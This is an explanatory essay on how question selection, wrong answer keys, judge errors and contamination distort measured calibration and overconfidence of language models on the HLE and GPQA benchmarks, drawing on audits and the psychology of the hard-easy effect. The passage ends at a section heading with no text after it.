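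The models used to filter questions for HLE still scored slightly above zero on it. The organisers' paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, attributes their few right answers to random variation between runs and lucky guesses. The organisers kept those questions instead of filtering more strictly.

Using several models makes the filter harder to pass. If four models each get 80% of questions right and their errors are unrelated, all four will fail only one or two questions in 1,000. If they all fail the same questions, 200 in 1,000 will pass the filter. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts in HLE's contest passed, so the models either shared many errors or faced many questions that none of them was likely to get right.

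This selection affects a later model only to the extent that it shares the old model's errors. Suppose a newer model answers the original 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong, so it is also calibrated. The examiner tests it only on the 200 questions that the old model failed.

| New model's errors among the 200 | Its accuracy on the 200 | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (errors unrelated to the old model's) | 90% | 0 points |
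| 60 | 70% | 20 points |
| 100 (all its errors shared) | 50% | 40 points |

On HLE, later models' errors overlap only partly. A page by Stanford's AIMS lab, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives question-by-question results for 19 later systems on 1,792 questions, with about seven systems tested on each. On some questions, every system tested failed, but 44% of systems solved one of the lab's sample questions and 78% solved another. The filter therefore probably distorts later models' calibration less than it distorted GPT-4o's.

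The September 2026 release of HLE-Rolling may make models look overconfident again. Its organisers replaced easy questions, and if current models had answered those questions correctly, the new edition selects for questions that these models get wrong.

### How much of HLE's overconfidence comes from the filter?

If the filter matters, the models used in it and their close relatives should look more overconfident than unrelated models. The first eight HLE results allow a rough test. The four filter models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) had an average calibration error of 86%, compared with 80.5% for the other four. But two of those other four were from the same families as filter models, o3-mini from o1's and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

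The two unrelated models give little support to the prediction. xAI's Grok 2 had 3.0% accuracy and an 87% calibration error, almost the same as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's error was ten points lower than o1's because it stated lower confidence. The filter can't explain that difference, since it raises calibration error by lowering accuracy.

Grok 2 may have shared nearly all the filter models' mistakes, in which case choosing questions those models failed made it look overconfident too. Or the questions may have been too hard for any 2024 model, which would make its high confidence a real fault. Eight models are too few to determine which explanation of Grok 2's result is correct.

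Selecting questions that models fail can't fully explain o1's overconfidence on HLE. A calibrated model with o1's average confidence of 93% would get 7 in every 100 answers wrong, so contributors to the contest would have needed about 186,000 attempts to produce 13,000 failures. They made about 70,000. This estimate assumes that o1 was as confident on all 13,000 questions as on the 2,500 in the final exam. It also ignores multiple-choice questions on which o1 may have been the one model allowed to be right. Neither simplification seems likely to account for such a large shortfall.

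The filter could still explain most of o1's apparent overconfidence. With 13,000 failures in 70,000 attempts, o1 was right at most about 81% of the time. If it stated 93% confidence throughout, it was overconfident by at least 12 points before any selection, compared with 85 points on HLE, so the filter could account for up to 73 of the 85 points. The share may be much smaller, because one right answer from any model was enough to reject a written-answer question, and o1 may have failed many of the rejected questions too. The organisers could settle this by comparing o1's confidence and accuracy across all the attempts.

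GPQA didn't select questions for being ones that models got wrong, so it avoids the direct form of the problem. There may still be a weaker, indirect effect, because GPQA Diamond favours questions that skilled people from other fields get wrong even with web access, and a model trained on the web might choose the same wrong answers. If so, a calibrated model could look slightly overconfident on Diamond.

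An older experiment supports the distinction between hard questions and questions chosen to fool models. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) tested BLIP, a small model that answers questions about images, on familiar questions, unfamiliar ones and adversarial ones, which people design to make models fail. BLIP's calibration was worst on the adversarial questions. It was systematically overconfident on those but not on the unfamiliar ones, although both kinds were outside its usual range.

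### Psychologists had this argument about people

In 1977, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described what became known as the hard-easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. In their studies, people chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They became underconfident on sets where they got more than about 75% of the questions right.

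Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that the choice of questions made people look overconfident. People judge an unfamiliar fact by cues that usually work. For example, when only one of two West German cities had a team in the top football division, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who relied on this cue could reasonably be 91% confident. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). A quiz made from the 9% of pairs in which the football cue fails would make a sensible person look very overconfident.

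To test this, they drew 25 West German cities at random and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by researchers | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

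Gigerenzer and colleagues then picked 50 of the city questions to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge set. The same students were overconfident again on these questions, although their answers had not changed. Keeping only questions that models fail has a very similar effect on a calibrated model.

Peter Juslin made a similar argument and, in an experiment published in 1994, asked people to choose the questions. According to Koriat (2017), questions that people had picked to test others' knowledge produced strong overconfidence, while random questions from the same subject areas produced none.

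Critics replied that random questions were simply easier. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found overconfidence on questions about American states, where people got between 49% and 68% right. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) therefore compared 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions with 35 groups who had answered random ones. Average confidence was 73% on both, but accuracy was 64% on selected questions and 72% on random ones. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 points on random ones.

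Selection therefore affected overconfidence even at equal difficulty, but about half the overconfidence on hard questions remained without it. Juslin and colleagues thought statistical effects could explain most of the remainder. Others disagreed, including Harvey (1997), who concluded in *Confidence in judgment*, a review of the field, that some overconfidence remains when researchers correct the choice of questions.

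Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, proposed random error in how people report confidence as another explanation. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of 100 hard ones. The person reports these chances as their confidence, but swaps the two figures on a fifth of the questions in each set. Their average confidence is then 82% on the easy questions and 58% on the hard ones, so they are underconfident by 8 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 8 on the hard ones, with no general tendency either way.

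Random error matters even more on HLE, where confidence can range from 0% to 100%. At 3% accuracy, average confidence can be at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high, so nearly any error looks like overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues warned that such a scale makes random error impossible to separate from real overconfidence. But random error can't easily explain o1's 93%, since even random percentages would average only 50%.

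A model might instead state its usual success rate on every question. If it is right on 93% of ordinary questions, it would be calibrated in ordinary use and very overconfident on HLE. Statistically, this is an extreme case of the hard-easy effect, but it is a serious weakness for users because the model gives no warning when a question is beyond it. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, concluded from a mathematical analysis that all types of judges show the effect in almost all cases, so finding it in a model is little evidence of what caused it.

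Selection can also hide good discrimination. The calibrated model that gave 95% and 20% confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 on all 1,000 questions. If it retried the 200 questions it failed and got a tenth of them right at each confidence level, its AUROC on those would be 0.5, no better than chance. Koriat (2018) argues that random questions may, conversely, make people look better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The weak relation between o3's confidence and accuracy on HLE may therefore understate its discrimination on ordinary questions.

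### Models are overconfident on hard questions without a filter

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the hard-easy effect in language models on questions that had not been selected for model failure. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models were overconfident on logic problems from American law-school admission tests, where they got 59% right. Nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

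The researchers also built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty is apparent from the question. It gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess their age at death and give its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability, so there are no trick questions or disputed answers.

| Margin allowed | Average confidence | True chance of being right |
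|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Models lowered their confidence on the harder version, but not enough. For each point by which a question got harder, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.17 points for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3's figure was almost exactly 1, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest figure, 0.05, and also the lowest calibration error of the first eight models on HLE.

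LifeEval shows that models can be very overconfident on hard questions even when the questions weren't selected because models fail them. But a reasoning model can infer from the question that guessing an age of death to within a year is hard, while it would have more trouble inferring that an examiner chose a plausible chemistry answer because other models had given it.

### Should a model recognise a hard exam?

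HLE's organisers argue that models that do so badly should recognise their uncertainty. A good forecaster considers how a question was chosen as well as its content. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a wine taster whose friend likes to test him with unusual bottles. Each wine may taste strongly of Portugal, but the taster knows that his friend sometimes picks misleading wines, so he expects to get fewer right than his confidence in each would suggest.

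The students in their experiment showed this pattern. They were overconfident by 14 points on individual general-knowledge answers, but their estimates of how many of the 50 they had got right were off by only about one on average. On the random city questions, they underestimated their score by about nine in 50, apparently because they expected the questions to be as tricky as those in a typical quiz. A researcher could try the same with HLE by asking a model to estimate its score after a block of questions. An accurate estimate would show that the model recognised that the exam was hard, even though it didn't lower its confidence in each answer.

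Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students that people usually overestimate their knowledge, but the warning didn't change their confidence. Feedback may work better. Sieck (2007) describes a 1987 experiment in which people became less overconfident after learning their results on a few hard early questions, as if they now expected a tricky test.

HLE's standard prompt doesn't mention how difficult the questions are or how the organisers chose them, and it gives no feedback. A model's only clue is the question itself. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which sounds more like an exam question than an ordinary request.

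That clue may not be enough. Suppose a model gets 80% of such questions right when ordinary users ask them, but only 3% when they come from a filtered exam. If it thinks the two sources equally likely, its confidence should be 41.5%:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 3% = 41.5%

The model would then be overconfident on the exam by 38.5 points and underconfident with ordinary users by the same amount. To justify stating 10% confidence, it would have to be 91% sure that it was taking the exam. A low calibration error on HLE may therefore require a model to recognise the exam, which doesn't help users with real questions.

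The reply is stronger for questions that are visibly obscure or need long calculations, because a model should doubt its answers to those whoever is asking. It is weaker for later models, because GPT-4o's failure on a question is poor evidence that a 2026 model will fail. A current model that based its confidence on the early HLE scores and stated 5% on every question would be far too cautious, since the best models now get about half right.

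Telling a model to expect problems can lower its confidence without making that confidence more useful. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked models to estimate how likely a piece of completed work was to be correct, then asked again with instructions to look for problems. In one software task, the estimate fell from 85% to 25% after the model found a real fault. But the confidence of OpenAI's model fell about equally on correct and incorrect work. A simple correction to its original estimates gave a calibration error of 1%, compared with 30% for the new instructions. The other models' confidence fell more on incorrect work, so the instructions made their estimates better at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work.

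The same distinction matters for any experiment that tells models how hard HLE is. If the prompt gives the average score, a model can look well calibrated by reporting that number as its confidence in every answer. A more informative experiment would tell models only that earlier models had failed these questions, then check whether confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones.

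## What do wrong answer keys do to the measurements?

An answer key has an error when its official answer to a question is wrong or is not the only defensible one. Such errors make models look less accurate and more overconfident than they are. They hardly affect a weak model's results, but they can account for most of a very strong model's apparent mistakes.

Suppose ten of an exam's 100 official answers are wrong. A model that knows every true answer and always states 100% confidence scores 90%, with a calibration error of 10%, although it made no mistakes. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its ten "wrong" answers have the same confidence as the rest. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 9, the penalty for a 90% confidence threshold, the model's total is zero, the same as if it had declined every question.

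If a share e of the official answers is wrong and the confidence threshold is t, this perfect model's average score per question is

1 − e / (1 − t)

| Wrong official answers | Accuracy | Apparent overconfidence | Score at threshold 0.5 | Score at threshold 0.75 | Score at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 3 points | +0.94 | +0.88 | +0.70 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 points | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0 |
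| 15.4% | 84.6% | 15.4 points | +0.69 | +0.38 | −0.54 |
| 26% | 74% | 26 points | +0.48 | −0.04 | −1.60 |

With 15.4% of the official answers wrong, a perfect model that couldn't spot the faulty questions would have only an 84.6% chance of matching the key on any question. Under a 90% threshold it would do best to decline everything, so the exam is unsuitable for studying that threshold.

Calibration scores compare a model's stated confidence with how often its answers earn the mark. When the answer key contains errors, the chance that an answer earns the mark differs from the chance that it is true. The perfect model in the first example could remove its calibration error by stating 90% on every question, which would accurately forecast its marks but understate what it knows.

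Wrong answer keys lower weaker models' scores less, because those models give fewer correct answers that could be marked wrong. If 15.4% of HLE's official answers are wrong, and the errors fall equally on questions that a model can and can't answer, GPT-4o's accuracy should have been 3.2% instead of 2.7%. That difference is negligible next to its calibration error of 89%. The current leader's accuracy should be about 65% instead of 54.8%, which would explain roughly ten points of its 39% calibration error. The same correction would explain about 8.5 points of the second-place model's 20% calibration error, so wrong answer keys could explain a larger share of a well-calibrated model's error.

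Wrong answer keys reduce measured discrimination most for models with high accuracy. A model that gets 190 of 200 questions right and is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones should have an AUROC of 1. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, 19 of its right answers are marked wrong along with its ten real mistakes, and its AUROC falls to 0.67. A model that recognises its mistakes equally well but gets only 100 questions right would still score 0.95.

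### How many of GPQA's answers are wrong?

David Rein, GPQA's lead author, has said that GPQA Diamond probably contains some mistakes. He started from the adjusted 74% agreement rate on the extended set, which means that up to 26% of those questions might be faulty. Diamond should have fewer because its entry rule is stricter, but two validators can still reach a wrong official answer, or the right one for a bad reason. Rein put the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guessed that it was near the top of that range. The only way he could think of to measure the share was for the writers and validators to discuss every question together.

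A rough calculation supports his guess. Suppose 74% of the extended set is sound, and experts match the official answer on 80% of sound questions and a quarter of faulty ones. They would then agree with the writers on 65.7% of all questions, close to the measured 65%. Two experts would both agree with the writers on sound questions making up 47% of the extended set, and by luck on faulty questions making up another 1.6%. About 3% of the questions that passed would therefore be faulty, or six or seven of Diamond's 198. The number would be higher if experts often shared the writers' misconceptions.

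Wrong official answers could therefore account for most of GPT-6 Astra's seven or so errors on Diamond, which makes those errors weak evidence of overconfidence.

A flawed question can still have a predictable answer. One GPQA physics question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but only a quantum channel, a process that changes states, has them. The question also gives a wrong coefficient in a formula. The second expert validator pointed out the wording problem too late for the writer to fix it. The first validator had noted that a solver could find the right option by elimination, and a physicist who wrote to Rein after the release could also tell which option was correct.

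Rein concluded that accuracy works as an ordinary measure only up to the share of questions that are sound. A model that scores above that share is getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He thought this a useful skill, since many jobs require people to anticipate errors. But it makes confidence harder to interpret, because 95% confidence in option C could be the probability the model assigns to C being true or to the writer having chosen C.

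Later audits have reported more errors. According to Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an independent researcher checked GPQA and two other benchmarks and found that up to 12% of questions had formatting errors, wrong official answers or more than one valid answer. The researcher explained why each question was flagged and released cleaned sets, on which the best models scored about 98%. The researcher blamed faulty questions for the fact that scores on GPQA Diamond appeared to stall at 92% to 93%.

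Current scores on the original Diamond are above that limit. If 12% of Diamond were broken, about 24 questions would be affected, but GPT-6 Astra's answers differ from the official ones on only about seven questions. Its answers would therefore have to match the official ones on at least 17 broken questions. This is possible, since a formatting error may leave the intended answer obvious, and when a question has two valid options, one of them still earns the mark. The "up to 12%" figure covers several datasets, so Diamond's share may be lower.

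Cleaning GPQA Diamond still leaves few model errors to analyze. A model with 98% accuracy makes only about four, although those are more likely to be real mistakes by the model.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination*, an independent audit of GPQA and HLE, starts with "failure saturation sampling", followed by checks with two judging models and brute-force mathematical verification. The auditor released the code and ten selected cases in January 2026. Good models fail nearly every question whose official answer is wrong. If the sampling favours questions that models keep failing, as its name suggests, it is therefore an efficient way to find wrong official answers, but it would overstate their share of the whole exam.

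### Why HLE attracts wrong answers

HLE's model filter has the same bias. A question enters the exam only if models fail to give the official answer, so an easy question with a wrong official answer passes as readily as a very hard one. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts in HLE's contest had wrong official answers, about 2,100 such questions would have passed the filter and made up 16% of the 13,000 that reached human reviewers. The reviewers didn't have to check every solution in full.

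In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a review of HLE's biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. FutureHouse combined its AI analysis with human review and released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

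HLE's organisers responded in a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers across the public exam. When they reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions, they found disagreement on about 18%. If they had counted every question where even one reviewer disagreed with the official answer, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%.

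The organisers argue that one reviewer's disagreement is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because that reviewer may not know the decisive fact. In some cases, another reviewer found an old paper that confirmed the official answer. The organisers also say that some questions draw on laboratory experience that a literature search would miss.

The estimated error rate can depend heavily on how many reviewers must object before a question counts as wrong. If three reviewers each wrongly objected to 5% of sound questions, and their mistakes were independent, 14% of those questions would draw at least one objection. But requiring several objections will miss errors that only one reviewer knows enough to spot. The 15.4% figure measures disagreement, so the true share of wrong answers could be higher or lower.

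### What happened when auditors corrected HLE

The largest published correction comes from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that also develops the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. First, outside experts assessed each question, its official answer and the explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to find cases where their answers consistently differed from the official one. Alibaba's reviewers then approved 668 questions without changes.

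In the second stage, two independent teams of experts, along with models, proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable. Alibaba's reviewers chose among the proposals or combined them, with instructions to preserve what each question was meant to test. They approved 1,143 revised questions and left 689, or 28%, as uncertain. The uncertain group includes questions that would need an unusual assumption or a specialist the researchers didn't have, so the questions in it aren't necessarily wrong. Most of the doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities fell into this group.

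Some errors were plain. One official answer traced a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements to the wrong part of the brain; the corrected answer is the midbrain. Others were more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. One question was what share of proposals should be accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because different calculations on a graphics chip produce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer testing a real system might defend the original.

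They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the changes, averaging five runs per question. "Edited questions" in the table are those whose wording or official answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, edited questions | Calibration error, edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74% → 45% |
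| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59% → 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55% → 46% | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70% → 39% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66% → 57% | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70% → 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73% → 63% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83% → 47% |

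Across all questions, accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points, and average calibration error fell by 8.9 points, from 56% to 47%, a reduction of about a sixth. The models' average confidence barely changed, so nearly all the improvement in calibration came from marking more of their answers right. Most of the overconfidence on HLE therefore remains after the corrections, although the uncertain questions may contain more errors. The models' accuracy ranking didn't change, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking were no longer tied.

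The results also show how many corrections affected the marking. Dividing a model's gain on all questions by its gain on the edited ones gives the share of the exam's questions that were edited. For five of the seven models, this is 26%, or about 560 questions. Most of the other revisions must have changed only the explanation, which isn't scored.

Not all of that 26% had unusable official answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20% of the original versions right and 50% of the repaired ones, so the official answers to many of the originals were still usable. In computer science, 95% of the wording defects were errors of formatting or notation. In relative terms, the seven models scored between 60% and 83% lower on the original versions than on the repaired ones. Completely wrong official answers on about 16% to 22% of the exam would have the same effect, and that range isn't far from the organisers'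 15.4%.

### Did the repairs favour the models?

The weaker models did surprisingly well on the repaired questions. Assuming 26% of the exam changed, Grok 4.1 Fast got about 24% of the unedited questions right and 43% of the repaired ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 31% and 47%. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both.

The model filter could produce this pattern. Some of the repaired questions may have been fairly ordinary ones that entered HLE only because their official answers were wrong. The unedited questions also include the uncertain ones, where models may still be losing marks unfairly.

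The corrections may have favoured answers that models tend to give. The prompt for the repairing model included earlier models' responses, and consistent disagreement from several models could trigger another expert check. Zhai and colleagues treated models' answers as supporting evidence and left the final decision to experts. But experts may too easily accept a confident, well-argued solution, especially when several models agree. If so, some mistakes shared by several models would have become official answers, making models look better calibrated than they are. Asking new experts to solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer would show how often this happened.

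### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers put their own corrections into HLE-Rolling, the changing edition of the exam. According to the Scale Labs page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, they had spent a year correcting it for the September 2026 release, using internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They intend it to replace the original exam when the best models approach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty questions prevent further progress.

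HLE-Rolling is a poor way to measure the effect of wrong official answers, because the same release replaced easy questions with harder ones. Corrections raise accuracy and harder questions lower it, so the two effects could cancel out and hide the improvement in marking. Comparing the two editions on only the questions they share would avoid this.

HLE-Diamond resizes and rebalances the exam to 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer each question once, without tools, and those that can read images also receive any accompanying pictures.

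Claude Opus 5.5 gets 78% of the reasoning questions in HLE-Diamond right, so at most 22% of their official answers can be wrong, unless the model reproduces some of the errors. It scores 58% on the knowledge questions, so the limit there is 42%. Disputes about knowledge questions can be harder to settle than disputes in mathematics, where a reviewer can often derive the answer again. A dispute about a rare species, for example, may depend on which source a reviewer trusts. Disputed answers might therefore explain some of the 20-point gap between the scores, but probably not most of it, because the organisers found only slightly more disagreement in biology, chemistry and health than in HLE as a whole.

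### When the judge is wrong

If the judge fails to recognise that a model's right answer matches the official one, the effect on accuracy and calibration is exactly the same as if the official answer were wrong. This is mostly a problem for HLE, and Scale Labs ask researchers who run the exam to publish the judging model and prompt they use.

The judge's errors probably matter less than wrong official answers. If the judge rejected 2% of right answers, the current leader would lose about 28 marks on HLE. It would lose about 250 if the official answers to 15.4% of questions were wrong.

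HLE's judge must answer yes or no, while the prompt Zhai and colleagues used to compare two answers in their audit also allowed "Uncertain". Giving HLE's judge that option and sending the uncertain cases to a person would improve the marking with little extra work, particularly for high-confidence answers, where a mistake changes the calibration figures most.

Letting the judge correct the official answers would be risky. The standard judge, o3-mini, answered only 13.4% of HLE's text questions correctly, so its answer would usually be worse than the question writer's. A stronger judge might make the same mistakes as the model it was marking. The instruction not to solve the problem avoids both risks, but it also makes the judge enforce every wrong official answer.

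### Can a model earn credit for objecting?

If a question is sound but its official answer is wrong, the model should give the true answer and be marked wrong, since it can't see the answer key. If the question itself is faulty, the model can notice the fault. For example, one HLE chemistry question gave molecular masses that made its equations impossible to satisfy. A good chemist would say so, then perhaps explain which answer the writer probably had in mind.

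HLE's scoring discourages models from objecting to faulty questions. The judge marks an objection without a final answer wrong, just as it does "I don't know", and records 100% confidence if the model leaves out a percentage. A model that ignores the contradiction and guesses the intended answer might be marked correct. Under the standard prompt, a model that notices the contradiction does best to object in its explanation, give the most likely answer and state low confidence. That protects its calibration, but the score doesn't show whether the model found a fault or didn't understand the question.

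Models seem slightly less confident when a question's wording is faulty. Zhai and colleagues compared confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions with errors in their statements. Every model was more confident on the repaired versions, with average increases ranging from 1.8 to 11.1 points across models. The researchers suggest using low confidence to flag questions that may be faulty. This signal looks too weak to use alone, because models are also less confident on sound questions that are hard. It also can't identify a wrong official answer to a well-written question.

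The pairs of original and repaired questions would allow a more direct test, in which researchers invite models to object and count how often they object to each version. A model that objects to 60% of the faulty originals but only 5% of the repaired versions is finding real faults, whereas a rate of 60% on both would show that it objects whether or not a question is faulty. Researchers could also ask for two percentages, the chance that the answer is true and the chance that it matches the official one, so that models could report a suspected mistake without refusing to answer.

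An exam could also award a point for a justified objection and subtract points for an unjustified one. The penalty matters because faulty wording is much less common than sound wording. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and a model objects to 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It makes 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. If each unjustified objection lost 3 points, under the same rule as for wrong answers, objecting would score better on average than abstaining only when the model was more than 75% sure that the question was faulty.

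Someone would still have to decide which objections were justified, as HLE's organisers did for people's objections in their bounty programme. Anyone marking models' objections would have to leave out questions whose status experts can't settle. Zhai and colleagues count 689 of these among HLE's 2,500 questions. Researchers who make questions unanswerable on purpose avoid this problem because they know what is wrong with each one.

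## What does contamination do to confidence and abstention?

Contamination is a model's access to test questions or answers, in training or through web search during the test. It usually makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it would be on new questions, and it can make a confidence threshold that a developer tuned on the exam unreliable on those questions. GPQA and HLE are public, and search agents have found copies of both online. There is little direct evidence of how contamination has changed models' confidence on either exam, because most studies measure only accuracy.

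### Better calibration from memorised answers

Suppose a model gets 40% of new questions right but states 80% confidence on each, so it is overconfident by 40 points. It then memorises the answers to 30% of a public exam and gives those answers with 100% confidence. On the rest of the exam it behaves as before.

| Measure | New questions | Exam with 30% memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 58% |
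| Average confidence | 80% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 28 points |
| RMS calibration error | 40% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Contamination improves every measure of confidence, but it doesn't make the model's confidence more reliable on questions outside its training data. The change in AUROC is the most misleading, because every answer given with 100% confidence on the exam is right, which makes the model seem able to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

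If a model memorises a share m of an exam perfectly and is fully confident in those answers, its overconfidence on the exam is

(1 − m) × (c − a)

where c and a are its average confidence and accuracy on new questions. A leak of 3% would therefore reduce a 40-point gap only to about 39 points.

The effect reverses if memorising an answer doesn't raise the model's stated confidence. A calibrated model that states 40% confidence on new questions and gets 40% of them right would get 58% of the contaminated exam right, still stating 40% confidence. It would look underconfident by 18 points.

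When models are as confident as those tested on HLE, leaked questions mostly hide their overconfidence, so HLE's high calibration errors are more likely to be too low than too high. GPT-4o and o1 came out before HLE, so leaked copies in training data can't have affected their errors of 89% and 83%. Later models may have trained on the questions. Memorising answers lowers a very confident model's calibration error just as learning the subject does, so the current leader's lower error of 39% could be due to either.

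The same caution applies to other public tests. Michael and colleagues found that models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across six question sets, most of them public. If the models had memorised some of the answers, their overconfidence on similar new questions would probably exceed nine percentage points.

### Why a tuned threshold fails on new questions

Suppose the developer of the model in the table wants it to answer as many questions as possible while getting at least half of its answers right. On the contaminated exam, the model can answer every question, because it gets 58% right. If it also answers every new question, it gets only 40% right. With one point for each correct answer and a one-point penalty for each error, its average score falls from +0.16 per question to −0.20.

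Based on the exam results, a developer who wants 75% of answers to be right would release only those given with 100% confidence, which cover 30% of the questions and are all correct. The model never states 100% confidence on new questions, so this rule would make it decline all of them.

Memorising the exam could cause a worse failure if it also trained the model to express certainty on any similar question. Suppose the model states 100% confidence on a tenth of new questions and gets 40% of those right. The developer expected no errors above the threshold, but 60% of the released answers are wrong.

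Leaks can also make sensible abstention look like undue caution. One way to check for undue caution is to make a model answer the questions it declined. Suppose a model should answer only if it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and it declined 100 questions because they looked like research problems, although it had memorised the answers to 30 of them. When made to answer, it gets those 30 right and 28 (40%) of the other 70. The total of 58 suggests that it should have answered. But on 100 new questions of the same kind, it would get only 40 right, so declining was the better policy.

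### Exam questions in training data

A model's training data may contain GPQA or HLE themselves, or close variants of their questions. Researchers have measured direct copying more thoroughly for older tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports matching text for 27.7% of MMLU's questions in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training models, and finds that newer benchmarks are gradually appearing in recent web data.

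Close variants of benchmark questions are harder to remove. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contained many questions with the same meaning as benchmark questions, even though its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such variants raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a comparison benchmark stayed flat. Accuracy also rose on MuSR questions whose variants the model hadn't seen, so it had learned something specific to the test without memorising each answer.

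The closest evidence on confidence comes from an experiment that included GPQA. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four small reasoning models on worked solutions to half the questions in each of six test sets. GPQA accuracy rose by two to nine points, with the largest gain from 43.9% to 53.2%. Even if that gain came entirely from the questions the model had seen, it would have answered only about 62% of them correctly, so it was far from having memorised them all.

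The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its own response. Training raised confidence by similar amounts on seen and unseen questions. On GPQA, models were more confident on a randomly chosen seen question than on an unseen one only 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would be 50%.

Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions. Contamination may therefore affect confidence on questions that never leaked. If accuracy on those questions rose as much as confidence, calibration may not have suffered. The probability a model assigns to a response's wording is also a weak guide to the confidence it states.

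Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, used changes in confidence to detect contamination. Their method measures the probability a model assigns to the text of a test item, then measures it again after showing the model another item from the same test. If the test is unfamiliar, the added item usually raises the probability by revealing the format and style. If the model has memorised the test, the added item often disrupts its recall and lowers the probability. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls.

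These scores separated known training data from newer datasets almost perfectly. The researchers then tested more than 40 recent models on widely used benchmarks. Most scored well below the range typical of models trained directly on a test, and the largest models generally scored very low. This is some evidence against wholesale memorisation, but a low benchmark-wide score can't rule out a few leaked questions. The method also requires token probabilities.

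High confidence alone is not evidence of contamination. *LogProber* (2024) notes that models are generally very confident about question-and-answer pairs from their training data, but can be equally confident about answers they have worked out.

### Rewording the questions

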